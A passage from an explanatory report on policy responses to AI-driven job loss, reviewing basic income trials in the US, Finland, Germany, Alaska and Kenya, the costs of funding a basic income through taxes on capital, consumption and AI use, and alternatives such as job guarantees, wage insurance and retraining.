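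Non-profit organisations gave 1,000 randomly chosen people $1,000 a month for three years, and another 2,000 people $50 a month for comparison. Participants were aged 21 to 40 when they joined. Their household incomes averaged about $29,900, so the larger payment raised household income by about 40 per cent. Only 58 per cent had a job at the start, according to ACF, a US government agency. The researchers had surveys and employers' reports of earnings, and 96 per cent of participants answered the last survey.

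Recipients worked one to two hours less a week than the comparison group, and their rate of participation in the labour market was 3.9 percentage points lower. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each extra dollar a household received, its income from other sources fell by 29 cents. A household in the $1,000 group received $11,400 a year more than one in the $50 group, so it lost about $3,300 of other income and ended up about $8,100 better off.

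Vivalt and colleagues found that recipients took longer to return to work, which added 0.8 months to an average spell of 7.8 months without a job. They found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs, and no significant effect on how many people started a business or completed a degree, although supporters of basic income often hope that it will let people hold out for a better job, train for one or start a business. Recipients spent most of the time they gained on leisure. The effect on earnings grew over the three years, which suggests that a longer trial might have found a larger effect.

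Recipients spent more on necessities, including $67 a month more on food and $52 more on rent. They also spent about 26 per cent more supporting other people, mostly relatives. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents spent more on their children and said they supervised them more closely.

Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but these gains faded in the second and third, according to an OpenResearch report that Futurism quotes. A companion paper on health, quoted in The Editors' *How “Effective” Is Guaranteed Income?*, found no benefit to physical health and ruled out even very small improvements.

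Income could still affect how long people live, despite the health result. The trial gave people in their twenties and thirties extra money for three years, which is a much weaker test than the large and lasting pay cuts of the Pennsylvania men who lost their jobs in the 1980s. Those men died at higher rates over the following decades.

### Why so many American pilots disagree

Mayors and charities have run dozens of smaller trials, and newspapers often report that recipients became more likely to work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), a review for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, counted 122 pilots between 2017 and 2025. These pilots paid a total of $481 million to more than 40,000 people. Only 30 of the pilots both assigned people at random and published results on employment.

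Across those 30 trials, the average effect was to raise the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage points. Across the four that paid at least 500 people, the average effect was to lower it by 3.2 points. The first average gives a trial with 100 recipients the same weight as one with 3,202, and small trials produce erratic results, with estimates here ranging from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20.

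Many participants also stopped answering surveys. Pilots for which the dropout rate could be calculated lost an average of 37 per cent of their participants, and a large trial in Los Angeles lost 55 per cent. If recipients who had found work were more likely to reply than those who hadn't, the payments would appear to have created jobs. Corinth and Mayhew warn that even the best pilots took place during the pandemic or soon afterwards, and may not predict the effects of a permanent national scheme.

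### Finland, Germany and Alaska

Finland's government ran a national trial of basic income. Throughout 2017 and 2018, the social insurance agency paid €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people chosen at random. The amount was close to their unemployment benefit, but they no longer had to show that they were looking for work, and they kept the payment if they found a job.

In the first year, recipients and the comparison group both worked about 50 days. In the second, recipients worked 78 days, six more than the comparison group. But the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from the basic income. In a survey, recipients rated their satisfaction with life at 7.3 out of 10, against 6.8 in the comparison group. Fewer than a third of recipients responded, so this difference is less reliable than the employment figures.

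The German charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid for its Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen with private donations. From June 2021, single people aged 21 to 40 on low to middle incomes received €1,200 a month for three years. The researchers compared 107 recipients with 1,580 similar people and published their main results in 2025. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week on average. Recipients saved more and reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction.

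The German and American results on work may not conflict. The German trial had only 107 recipients, so it could easily have missed a fall in working time of an hour or two a week, which is all that OpenResearch found. Most of the German participants also had steady jobs, while many of the Americans were out of work when the payments began.

Alaska offers evidence on a payment that people expect to continue. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, a yearly dividend from a fund built from oil revenue. The dividend was $1,606 in 2019, or $6,424 for a family of four. Marinescu and the economist Damon Jones compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trends before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of people with a job, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points.

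Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people used Alaska's dividend to work less, while others found jobs because Alaskans had more to spend in local shops and restaurants. A trial that pays a thousand people scattered over two states cannot detect jobs created by this extra spending. But the dividend is far too small to live on, so we can learn little from it about how many people would leave work if they could afford to.

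### Whole villages in Kenya

The longest trial is in rural Kenya, where the charity GiveDirectly began paying every adult in some villages about $22.50 a month in 2018. Abhijit Banerjee, Tavneet Suri and three other economists compared 295 villages. The charity promised the monthly payments for 12 years in 44 villages and for two years in 80. People in 71 villages received about $500 at once, and people in the other 100 received nothing.

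After about two years, people in the villages that received payments were working as much as people elsewhere, but they had moved from working for others to running their own businesses. People promised payments for 12 years started more businesses than those promised payments for two, even though both groups had received the same amount by then. Many had joined savings clubs whose members take turns collecting the whole pot, which turned small monthly payments into enough money to invest. People who received a single large sum also started many businesses, but those on monthly payments reported better mental health. When the pandemic began in 2020, recipients were somewhat less likely than others to go hungry.

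The promise of future money therefore changed how people used the money they already had. This is a reason to be careful when interpreting any short trial, because people who know the payments will stop may plan quite differently from people who can count on them for life.

### Why the effects on work differ

A Kenyan woman who wants to sell cooked food may be unable to afford a stove or borrow the money for one, and a payment lets her start. Most workers in Illinois or Finland do not have to buy equipment before taking a job, so extra money is more likely to let them take time off. Kenyan recipients also had neighbours who had received money and could become their customers.

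Low incomes do not guarantee this result. Vivalt and colleagues cite a review of seven government cash programmes in poorer countries that found no consistent effect on work, but they also cite a South African study that found people worked much less when an older relative began to draw a pension. That pension was unusually large, about twice the median income per person among black South Africans. Later research also counted relatives who had used the pension money to move away and look for work, and found that employment had risen slightly.

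The size of a payment matters in rich countries too. Baby's First Years, a trial that paid $333 a month to 400 low-income American mothers, found no effect on whether they worked. In the four largest pilots that Corinth and Mayhew reviewed, a payment that raised income by 10 per cent reduced employment by about 1.8 per cent on average. At that rate, a payment worth 40 per cent of income would reduce employment by about 7 per cent, and one worth 100 per cent by about 18 per cent.

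But people may respond differently once they can live on the payment alone. Suppose someone needs $2,000 a month and earns $20 an hour. With a basic income of $1,000, she still has to work 50 hours a month, but with $2,000 she can stop. In Jacobs's survey, a slight majority of workers said they would leave their jobs in return for 80 per cent of their pay, a much larger response than any of these trials has measured. No trial has tested that answer by offering workers that much money for life.

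Finland's trial left unemployed recipients hardly richer than before, but let them keep €560 a month on top of any wages. This had no measurable effect on employment in the first year, although economists would expect it to encourage work. Low pay, poor health or a lack of suitable jobs may have kept people out of work more than the benefit rules did.

Temporary payments could lead people to cut their work either less or more than a permanent income would. A bookkeeper with three years of payments might keep working because she will need her career in the fourth year, while another might take time off because the money will soon end. Studies of lottery winners avoid this problem because winners keep their money, but the results disagree. Vivalt and colleagues report that in two studies winners cut their work less than OpenResearch's recipients did, and in a third they cut it more.

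### If nobody needed the work

When a nurse works less in 2026, patients wait longer and the government collects less tax. In the earlier example based on Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, output would drop by only 1 per cent if everyone stopped working, so her decision to work less would hardly matter. The objection that basic income makes people work less would then be much weaker.

A country that paid everyone enough to live on before machines could do the work might run short of carers and electricians, while one that waited too long would leave people without an income. Mureithi reports that Kirsten Herrmann of Mein Grundeinkommen wants basic income in place before a crisis in the labour market. The trials suggest that a partial payment could start early without many people leaving work, and a government could then raise it as demand for labour fell. Nobody has tested how people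 would respond to such increases.

The disappointing results on wellbeing may not apply to a society without jobs either. OpenResearch compared people who received $1,000 a month with people who received $50, and both groups could also draw on wages, relatives and public benefits. People whose wages had disappeared for good might go hungry without a basic income, so a payment that leaves workers no happier in its third year could still keep them alive.

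Trials also leave out the taxes that a national scheme would need. Donors paid for the German and Kenyan trials, and Finland's taxpayers far outnumbered the 2,000 recipients they supported.

### Prices, status and politics

Payments to 1,000 people across two large states are too small to change rents in either. If everyone received $1,000 a month, landlords could charge more wherever people competed for too few homes, and part of the payment would end up with them. Nicholson, in *Sorry Elon, universal basic income won’t solve the AI jobs apocalypse*, expects prices to rise in housing, health and care, where scarce land, planning rules and professional licences limit supply. Musk's argument about inflation does not rule this out, because robots could make most goods cheap while city-centre flats became more expensive.

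The best experimental evidence on prices comes from rural Kenya, where Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. The payments came to over 15 per cent of the local economy, but prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average. The researchers think this was because local businesses had spare capacity. A grain mill that stands idle for half the day, for example, can serve more customers without raising its prices. Extra cash would be more likely to raise rents in a city with no empty flats. In an AI economy, the owners of compute might also bid for the land and energy that people need, and no trial has reproduced those conditions.

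Trials are a poor guide to how recipients would feel about their place in society. People chosen for a trial are lucky, and most people around them still work. Someone with no prospect of work might see the same payment as charity or as proof that nobody needs them. The Kenyan trial avoids part of this problem by paying whole villages, but the villagers used the money to do more business with each other, so it did not test a life without work.

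The trials provide even less evidence about political effects. The payments in the OpenResearch trial came from non-profit organisations, so OpenResearch's *Key Findings* can describe how cash itself affects people's attitudes, but not how they would treat a government they depended on. Recipients' political views changed little, though Miller's *New Research* reports some evidence that they came to see work as more important. If Americans kept that attitude after losing their jobs, they might demand jobs from politicians even when they already had an income.

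Nicholson worries that a basic income funded by AI companies would make citizens passive beneficiaries of a system they no longer take part in. Mureithi, in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, supports basic income but is concerned that companies could use it to win acceptance for automation while keeping ownership and most of the gains. No trial tests either possibility, because participants kept whatever economic and political power they already had.

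A trial also cannot show whether a government would keep paying people it no longer needed. A trial in Ontario, Canada, came closest to showing that risk, by accident. In 2017 the province promised about 4,000 people on low incomes three years of payments, which fell as their earnings rose. The party that won the June 2018 election cancelled the trial within weeks, although it had said during the campaign that it would let it continue. Payments ended in March 2019. Some recipients had enrolled in courses or signed leases because they expected the money to last. They could at least look for work when it stopped, but that would do little for people whose labour had lost its value.

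## Who would pay for a basic income if wages shrank?

A basic income that people could live on would cost a rich country a large part of its output, and most governments depend heavily on taxes on work. If AI shifted income from workers to the owners of capital, the money would still exist, but governments would have to tax the owners to get it. Land is easy to tax but earns too little to fund a basic income. AI companies could earn far more, but they can record their profits abroad. Countries that lose jobs to AI and host none of the companies that profit would be in the hardest position.

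### What a basic income costs

Suppose a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, is $50,000 per person. Paying everyone $10,000 a year would then cost 20 per cent of GDP, whatever the size of the population.

Nayebi (2025), in *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?*, estimates that paying every adult in the United States $12,000 a year would cost about 11 per cent of 2024 GDP. The official poverty guideline for a single person that year was $15,060, and paying every adult that much would have cost nearly 14 per cent of GDP, or about $4 trillion.

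Replacing existing benefits would reduce the bill. Social Security, which pays pensions and disability benefits, cost about 5 per cent of GDP. Food stamps, unemployment insurance and the other main benefits for people on low incomes cost roughly 1 per cent more. Abolishing them all would cut the net cost to about 8 per cent. But the average retired worker received nearly $23,000 a year from Social Security, so most pensioners would be poorer. If the government kept Social Security and abolished only the rest, the net cost would be about 13 per cent. Public health insurance would continue in either case.

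Much of this money would return to the people who paid it. A nurse who pays $10,000 more in tax and receives a $10,000 basic income is no worse off. But the government would still need tax rates high enough to collect the full amount.

### When less income comes from work

Suppose a country has an output of 100 and a labour share of 60 per cent. Its government taxes wages at 25 per cent, leaves capital untaxed and collects 15. If the labour share falls to 10 per cent, the same tax raises only 2.5. To keep spending 15 and add a basic income worth 20, the government needs 35. It would have to raise the missing 32.5 by taxing the 90 that capital now earns at about 36 per cent.

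Before wages shrank, the same basic income would have needed an even higher tax on capital. The tax on wages would have raised 15, and the other 20 would have had to come from only 40 of capital income, a rate of 50 per cent. A falling labour share therefore doesn't make a basic income unaffordable, but it means the existing tax on wages raises very little.

Raising that tax would not help much. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a government could collect from wages, given that people work less as the tax rises. As a share of output, the limit is

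(1 − α)/(1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the limit is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent. When the labour share is 10 per cent, the limit is 9.5 per cent, and reaching it would take a 95 per cent tax on wages.

European governments could face a milder version of this problem much sooner. They tax labour income at about 37 per cent and capital income at about 20 per cent, so each euro that moves from wages to profits costs them about 17 cents. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models what happens if machines take over another 5 per cent of tasks in the private sector and 2.5 per cent in public services. In the model, output grows by 12 per cent, but the EU's combined budget deficit widens by 0.87 per cent of output, almost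 entirely because income moves from labour to capital.

This assumes that people want more health care and education as they become richer, and that governments provide them. If governments instead keep public services at their old level, the deficit shrinks by 1.54 per cent of output. They could expand services by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit, which is less than the 11.3 per cent people would want.

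The forecast's main weakness is its assumption that pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as the economy. Many countries tie benefits to prices or wages, which grow more slowly in the model. Bastani and colleagues calculate that such rules would save more than enough to cover the extra deficit. But they also leave out any rise in unemployment, which would increase the deficit.

### Would growth pay for it?

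Economic growth makes a basic income more affordable only if the payment rises more slowly than GDP. Suppose a payment costs 14 per cent of GDP and the economy doubles in size. If the payment rises only with prices, its cost falls to 7 per cent of GDP. If it rises with GDP, it still costs 14 per cent.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote in an essay that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity" (quoted in Hogg, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*). According to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Amodei suggests that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour.

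A payment tied to prices would become easier to afford, but its recipients would fall further behind the owners of AI. The payment might not even keep them fed if food, housing and energy prices rose faster than other prices.

Growth also cannot make up for very low tax rates. Nayebi estimates how productive AI would have to become before taxes on its earnings could fund a payment worth 11 per cent of GDP. If the government took 14.5 per cent of those earnings, roughly what the US corporate tax collects, AI would have to be 5.6 times as productive as earlier automation at the same tasks. If the government took a third, 3.2 times would be enough.

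The first of these estimates is impossible on its own assumptions. It assumes that 60 per cent of AI's earnings go on running costs, so the government would collect less than 6 cents of each dollar AI earns, or less than 6 per cent of GDP even if AI earned the entire national income. With a tax of one third, AI would still have to earn more than four-fifths of the national income. This strengthens Nayebi's broader argument that better AI does not guarantee enough revenue, because revenue depends heavily on the share that the state can claim.

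### Why capital is hard to tax

Few workers emigrate because of a tax rise, but investors can move their money quickly. Suppose they can earn 5 per cent a year after tax abroad. A data centre taxed at 36 per cent at home would have to earn 7.8 per cent before tax to match that, and investors will build elsewhere if they expect it to earn less. If a third of the capital income in the earlier example left the country, the government would need a 54 per cent tax on the rest to pay for the same spending, which would drive out still more capital.

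How much a tax on profits discourages investment depends on which profits it taxes. Economists use "normal return" for the minimum return investors need to go ahead with a project, and "rent" for anything above that. An investor who needs 5 per cent and earns 15 per cent would still build a data centre if the government took most of the extra 10 percentage points. A tax on the normal return would stop some projects. But the two are hard to tell apart, because a huge profit may be compensation for the risk that the project would fail.

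In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) compare the main proposals and conclude that few are likely to reduce inequality permanently once AI can do all essential work. Those few include taxing capital and sharing out the revenue, and spreading ownership of the capital. They reason that software is easy to copy, so chips and robots will limit production, and the owners of those machines will receive nearly all income. They also expect those owners to lobby for a basic income that grows more slowly than their profits.

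A government could also charge owners before the machines are built. One proposal in the survey is for countries to limit the number of robots and chips, auction permits to build them and pay the proceeds to citizens. Permits are harder to avoid than a tax on profits, because companies have to buy them before they can build. But a country that imposed a limit alone would push construction abroad.

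### Taxing what people spend

Korinek and Lockwood would rely first on consumption taxes. A steady tax on spending falls on wages, dividends and inherited wealth when people spend them. It does not penalise saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or in ten years. Companies also gain less by moving abroad, since the government collects the tax where their customers live.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate that raising all current US tax revenue, about 25 per cent of GDP, from consumption alone would require a tax of 37.5 per cent. Adding the poverty-line payment would raise the rate to about 58 per cent. A person who bought $20,000 worth of goods would pay $11,600 in tax and receive $15,060, while a person who bought $200,000 worth would pay $116,000. The tax alone would be hard on poor people, who spend nearly everything they have, but the payment would leave them better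 off overall.

Such rates would encourage people to buy things off the books or do more for themselves, such as cooking at home instead of eating out. A more serious problem is that the richest owners might spend very little of their income. If the owner of an AI company spends $10 million a year and reinvests $10 billion, the tax applies only to the $10 million.

The problem would be worst if AI systems controlled most of the economy and used its output for purposes other than human consumption. Korinek and Lockwood say that governments would then have to tax AI capital directly. They compare setting the tax to harvesting, because taking more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best annual tax on the capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4 per cent. Under another common assumption about how people value future consumption, it is about 11 per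 cent. Both results assume that an AI that owned all the capital would pay its taxes.

Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the Brookings Institution's page on *Public finance in the age of AI*. The company had no input into the analysis.

### Land, robots and AI use

Nobody can move land abroad, and taxing it does not reduce the supply. But land and other natural resources earn less than 5 per cent of national income, by an estimate that Growiec and colleagues cite. Even a tax that took all that income would pay for only about a third of the American poverty-line payment. A land tax could raise much more if the owners of AI bid up the price of land, which is also when people living on wages would most need help. Tax officials would still have to separate the value of a site from the value of the data centre on it.

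A robot tax, which is a charge on each machine or on what it earns, is better at slowing automation than at raising money. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains why a general tax on profits does not slow automation. If replacing a worker adds $100 to a firm's profits, a 36 per cent tax still leaves the firm $64 better off. A charge of $120 per robot would make the firm keep the worker, but the government would collect nothing because the firm would buy no robot.

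Other proposals tax the use of AI. Language models process text in small units called tokens, and AI companies usually bill business customers by the token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a percentage surcharge on that bill. The government of the user's country would collect it, so a customer in Greece would pay the tax to Greece even if the servers were in Texas. Cloud companies would check the token counts. If they could not verify the counts, officials could base the tax on average use of that type of model or, as a last resort, demand access to the system.

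*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) summarises Dave Friedman's objections to token taxes. AI companies decide how to divide text into tokens, so they could reduce the count without changing the service. Prices per token have also fallen about 200-fold a year, so a fixed tax per token would soon exceed the price. A tax set as a percentage of the bill avoids most of these problems, but a firm that runs a free model on its own computers has no bill to tax. For that case, Irwin and colleagues suggest only that governments keep a register of advanced chips.

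The bigger drawback for a basic income is that Irwin and colleagues exempt businesses from the token tax. A bank that replaced its clerks with AI would pay none, even though the government would lose the tax on the clerks' wages. The exemption makes economic sense because taxing what firms use in production leads them to produce less efficiently. But it limits the tax mainly to consumers' own use of AI.

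Amodei has suggested a 3 per cent levy on revenue from the use of AI models, which could include revenue from business customers. If American customers spent $3 trillion a year on AI, about a tenth of GDP, the levy would raise $90 billion a year, or roughly $340 per adult.

### How much could the owners of AI collect?

A higher tax on AI companies could raise far more if a few of them controlled the market and charged well above their costs. In Wossnig's model, the owner of an AI system collects a rent from everyone who uses it. If this rent stays at a quarter of the value produced in the part of the economy that does cognitive work, it equals about an eighth of national output. It rises to a fifth of output if AI-run production takes over more of the economy, a quarter if the owners gain more power to raise prices, and nearly half if both happen.

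These figures are assumptions about a mature market, and Wossnig notes that the leading AI companies were still losing money in mid-2026. Growiec and colleagues expect income from AI software, as a share of output, to rise for a while and then shrink towards zero, which would make a token tax useless in the long run. The disagreement is largely about competition. If many companies offer similar models, customers will pay little more than the cost of running them, and most income will go to the owners of chips and robots. If a few companies keep a lead, they will receive much of that income.

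The rent is especially hard to tax in a country that imports its AI. Suppose a British firm replaces its staff with an American company's model. It pays the American company a licence fee and deducts the fee from its taxable profits, so British corporate tax never reaches the money. Wossnig simulated several ways for Britain to respond, using the lowest of the four estimates of the rent:

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
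|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

Even the robot tax and AI levy together would raise much less than a poverty-line basic income would cost. Tax treaties usually cap taxes on licence fees well below 30 per cent, and AI companies might offer less in a country that taxed them. In one version of the model, a modest reaction of this kind reduces output by about a fifth.

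The ownership figures depend on foreign companies reinvesting in Britain everything they earn there. If they took it all home as goods instead, they would end up owning none of the country's capital, but output would be about 30 per cent lower. A country that hosts the AI companies, such as the United States, can use ordinary taxes on wealth, dividends and capital gains, because most of the owners live there.

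### Countries that lose the jobs

Britain would at least have AI customers to tax. Mureithi (2026) points out in *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* that Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines have large workforces in outsourced services such as customer support and data work. If an American bank replaced its call centre in Manila with AI, the Philippines would lose the wages and the tax on them. It couldn't recover that money by taxing AI use, because the bank would be using the AI in the United States. Irwin and colleagues argue that their tax would reduce global inequality. That may be true for AI that people in poorer countries use themselves, but the tax would not help those countries when foreign companies automate outsourced jobs.

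Governments whose countries have AI customers may still be afraid to tax AI services. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened retaliatory tariffs. Canada dropped its own digital tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, because American companies could hardly abandon a market as large as the EU. Kenya alone would have much less bargaining power.

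A wider agreement would need a minimum tax rate, so that companies could not pressure countries into undercutting each other's taxes. More than 130 governments agreed in 2021 on a minimum tax of 15 per cent on the profits of large companies, but in January 2026 they agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main rules. Tax officials would also have to share information about where AI companies earn their money and where they record it.

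None of this would give the Philippines a claim on the profits from an AI that answers American telephone calls. Tax rules divide profits among the countries where companies operate, have their headquarters or find their customers, but do not compensate countries for lost jobs. Richer countries would therefore have to send money abroad directly every year, to people who cannot vote in their elections. Paying everyone in the world $1,000 a year would cost about $8 trillion, or 7 per cent of world output. Rich countries give about 0.3 per cent of their national income in foreign aid.

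## Could policy keep people in paid work?

Governments can do a lot to keep people in paid work while the economy still needs their labour. Wage insurance, retraining and temporary taxes on automation help people move into new jobs, so these policies would fail if AI left no other jobs. A government could still create jobs, or reserve some for humans, and these could give people a routine and a place in society. But most people in such jobs would have little bargaining power, because nobody would suffer much if they stopped working.

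### Should work be the goal?

Gene Sperling, who led the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, thinks a government facing mass job loss should aim for full employment instead of compensating people for losing their jobs. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) criticises basic income and newer plans to give every American shares in AI companies or dividends from them. He argues that supporters of such plans undervalue the purpose and company people find at work, and that the plans' cost would leave little money for creating jobs. The plans would also do little to raise pay. Employers offer more when workers are scarce, so full employment gives workers bargaining power that a monthly cheque does not.

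Sperling's main example is the New Deal. During the Great Depression, President Roosevelt's aides told him that cheques could cost much less than work programmes, which had to house, feed, transport and supervise people. Roosevelt still preferred to offer work. Sperling cites data showing that men who joined the Civilian Conservation Corps, which employed young men in forests and parks, lived longer and earned 4.6 per cent more over their lives. But those men went on to an economy where nearly all of them were needed once the war came.

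If machines do the work better, full employment could mean preserving jobs that have no purpose. Jason Furman, an economist who used to chair the White House Council of Economic Advisers, has said that if he ran the council today and had to choose between 20 staff economists and current AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. He stands by that remark in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (Furman, 2026). The government could still employ the 20 economists, but they would know that the president was reading the AI's analysis instead of theirs.

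Furman also worries about people who learn by doing junior work. A junior economist may be worth employing even if AI writes better memos than she does, because in 20 years she could be the senior economist who decides whether to trust its memos, provided that senior job still exists.

Sperling proposes creating jobs in areas such as care, where people need more help than they get, and recognising and paying for some of the unpaid care that people already provide. This is a strong answer for as long as many old people lack carers and machines cannot look after them.

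In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu (2025) says the right policy depends on how long the job losses last. If they are short-lived, she recommends that governments insure workers' incomes and help them move to other industries. If joblessness is widespread and persistent, she puts more weight on guaranteeing an income and less on promoting employment.

### A guaranteed job

In September 2026 Ayanna Pressley, a Democratic congresswoman, reintroduced a resolution calling for every American adult to have a legal right to a public job. The federal government would pay for the jobs and local authorities would run them (Rep. Ayanna Pressley's office, *With Unemployment Rising Under Trump, Pressley Renews Call for Federal Job Guarantee*, 2026). The work would include caring for children and old people, building transit systems and protecting the environment. The jobs would pay at least $25 an hour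 (Main Street Independent, *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee*, 2026). The resolution would not itself create the programme. A separate bill would test a job guarantee in up to 15 areas of high unemployment (Sen. Cory Booker's office, *Booker, Watson Coleman Reintroduce Legislation to Establish a Pilot*, 2026).

At $25 an hour, a full-time job pays $52,000 a year. Employing all 6.9 million Americans who were unemployed in November 2026 would cost about $360 billion in wages, or 1.2 per cent of 2024 GDP, excluding benefits, supervisors and materials. The true cost could be several times higher. The median American job paid $23.80 an hour in May 2024, so about half of all jobs paid less than the guarantee would. Private employers would have to raise wages or lose workers to the government.

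This effect can be strong, as it was in India. A 2005 law promised every rural household up to 100 days a year of paid manual work, such as digging ponds and building roads, although officials often failed to provide it. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar studied a reform that used biometric cards to pay the workers more reliably. The state of Andhra Pradesh introduced it earlier in randomly chosen subdistricts. The reform raised the earnings of households in the scheme by 14 per cent, and 86 per cent of the gain came from work outside the scheme, because landowners had to pay more once people had a dependable alternative.

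Austria tested a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. From October 2020, the public employment service offered every long-term unemployed resident a job in workshops, gardens or local services. The economists Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner randomly assigned 62 people to start either in the first group or a couple of months later, and also compared them with similar people in other towns. Participants had higher incomes, more structure in their days and more contact with others, and they felt more valued, but their physical health did not improve. The scheme cost about €30,000 per participant per year, roughly the employment service's estimate of what a year of unemployment costs the state.

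The Austrian jobs gave participants some of what the villagers of the 1930s had lost. But the trial was small and most of the participants' neighbours had ordinary jobs, so it cannot show whether a guaranteed job would bring the same respect if nearly everyone's job were guaranteed.

A job guarantee could continue if redundancy lasted, but it would cost much more. Employing 100 million Americans at $52,000 each would cost $5.2 trillion, or nearly 18 per cent of 2024 GDP, while a poverty-line payment to every adult would cost about $4 trillion. A much larger economy could afford either. However, the Indian workers gained mainly because landowners needed them. If employers had machines instead, the guarantee would not push up private wages, and a strike by people in guaranteed jobs would do little damage because the economy would not need their work.

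*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, describes a cheaper alternative to guaranteeing everyone a job. A tax on large AI companies would pay for grants that create jobs building housing, modernising infrastructure and expanding care. The tax rate would rise with unemployment, so the programme would grow when more people needed work.

### Insurance against lower pay

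Most people who lose a long-held job find another, but often at much lower pay, as the Pennsylvania steelworkers did. Wage insurance covers part of the difference for a limited time. In 2005 Brookings published a proposal by Lael Brainard, Robert Litan and Nicholas Warren to pay displaced full-time workers half the drop in their wages, up to $10,000 a year for two years. A bookkeeper who had earned $60,000 and took a job at $44,000 would receive $8,000 a year.

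Brainard and colleagues put the cost at $3.5 billion a year, or $25 per worker. Prices have risen by about two-thirds since then, so the same scheme would now cost about $6 billion. Even if AI displaced ten times as many people, it would cost around 0.2 per cent of GDP. Litan (2026) returns to the idea in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, designing a new policy for workers displaced by AI.

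Wage insurance is cheap partly because it pays only people who have found work, which also gives unemployed people a reason to accept a job sooner. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American programme that offered it to workers aged 50 or over who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. They compared people just above and just below the age limit. Those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years, and the programme paid for itself through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments. In an earlier randomised trial in Canada, wage insurance had only a small effect on how quickly people found work.

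Unemployment insurance supports people while they look for work. A bill introduced by Senator Ron Wyden in October 2026 would double the benefit period to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (2026), from the think tank the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses does not justify delaying help for workers.

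Help that starts early need not be specific to AI. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* makes the case for general policies. A practical advantage of such policies is that a clerk who lost her job would not have to prove that AI, rather than falling sales, was the cause.

None of this would support people through lasting redundancy. Someone who never finds another job gets nothing from wage insurance, and unemployment benefits run out after a year even under Wyden's bill. Insurance also needs many people to pay in while few claim. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* warns that automation could sharply reduce the number of people paying into social insurance just as more people need it.

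The economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, describes insurance that would pay out if most people stopped working. Suppose a share in a global index fund costs $100. A bank could split it into two tickets, one that gives its holder the share if most people stop working by a certain date and one that does so if they don't. Exactly one ticket will pay, so together they are worth $100. If the first costs $10, a worker can buy ten for the price of one share. That ticket could, for example, pay out if the share of people in the labour force fell from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in less than ten years.

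A slower decline would not trigger the payment. People with no savings could not buy the tickets, and neither could people born after the jobs had gone. Ticket holders would also need courts that still enforced their claims when the holders had little other power.

### Retraining

Many of the bills before Congress in late 2026 would pay for training. *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026), from Sen. Mark Kelly's office, quotes supporters of one that would tax the technology industry to fund training and paid work that leads to a credential. According to Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*, former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo has raised $500 million for Raise Us, a programme whose partners include Bank of America and Anthropic. That is enough for $5,000 of training for each of 100,000 people.

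Past programmes have had widely varying results. In a large evaluation for the US Labor Department, researchers randomly assigned job seekers in 28 areas to different levels of help. People who got individual help from staff earned more than those who got only basic services. Access to money for training made no clear difference over the next 30 months, although some people in the other groups found training elsewhere.

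Courses designed for a particular industry have done much better. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found that the programmes raised earnings by 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training. But they screened applicants for ability and motivation, so they might help other people less. Some also prepared people for computer support and office jobs, which AI may soon do.

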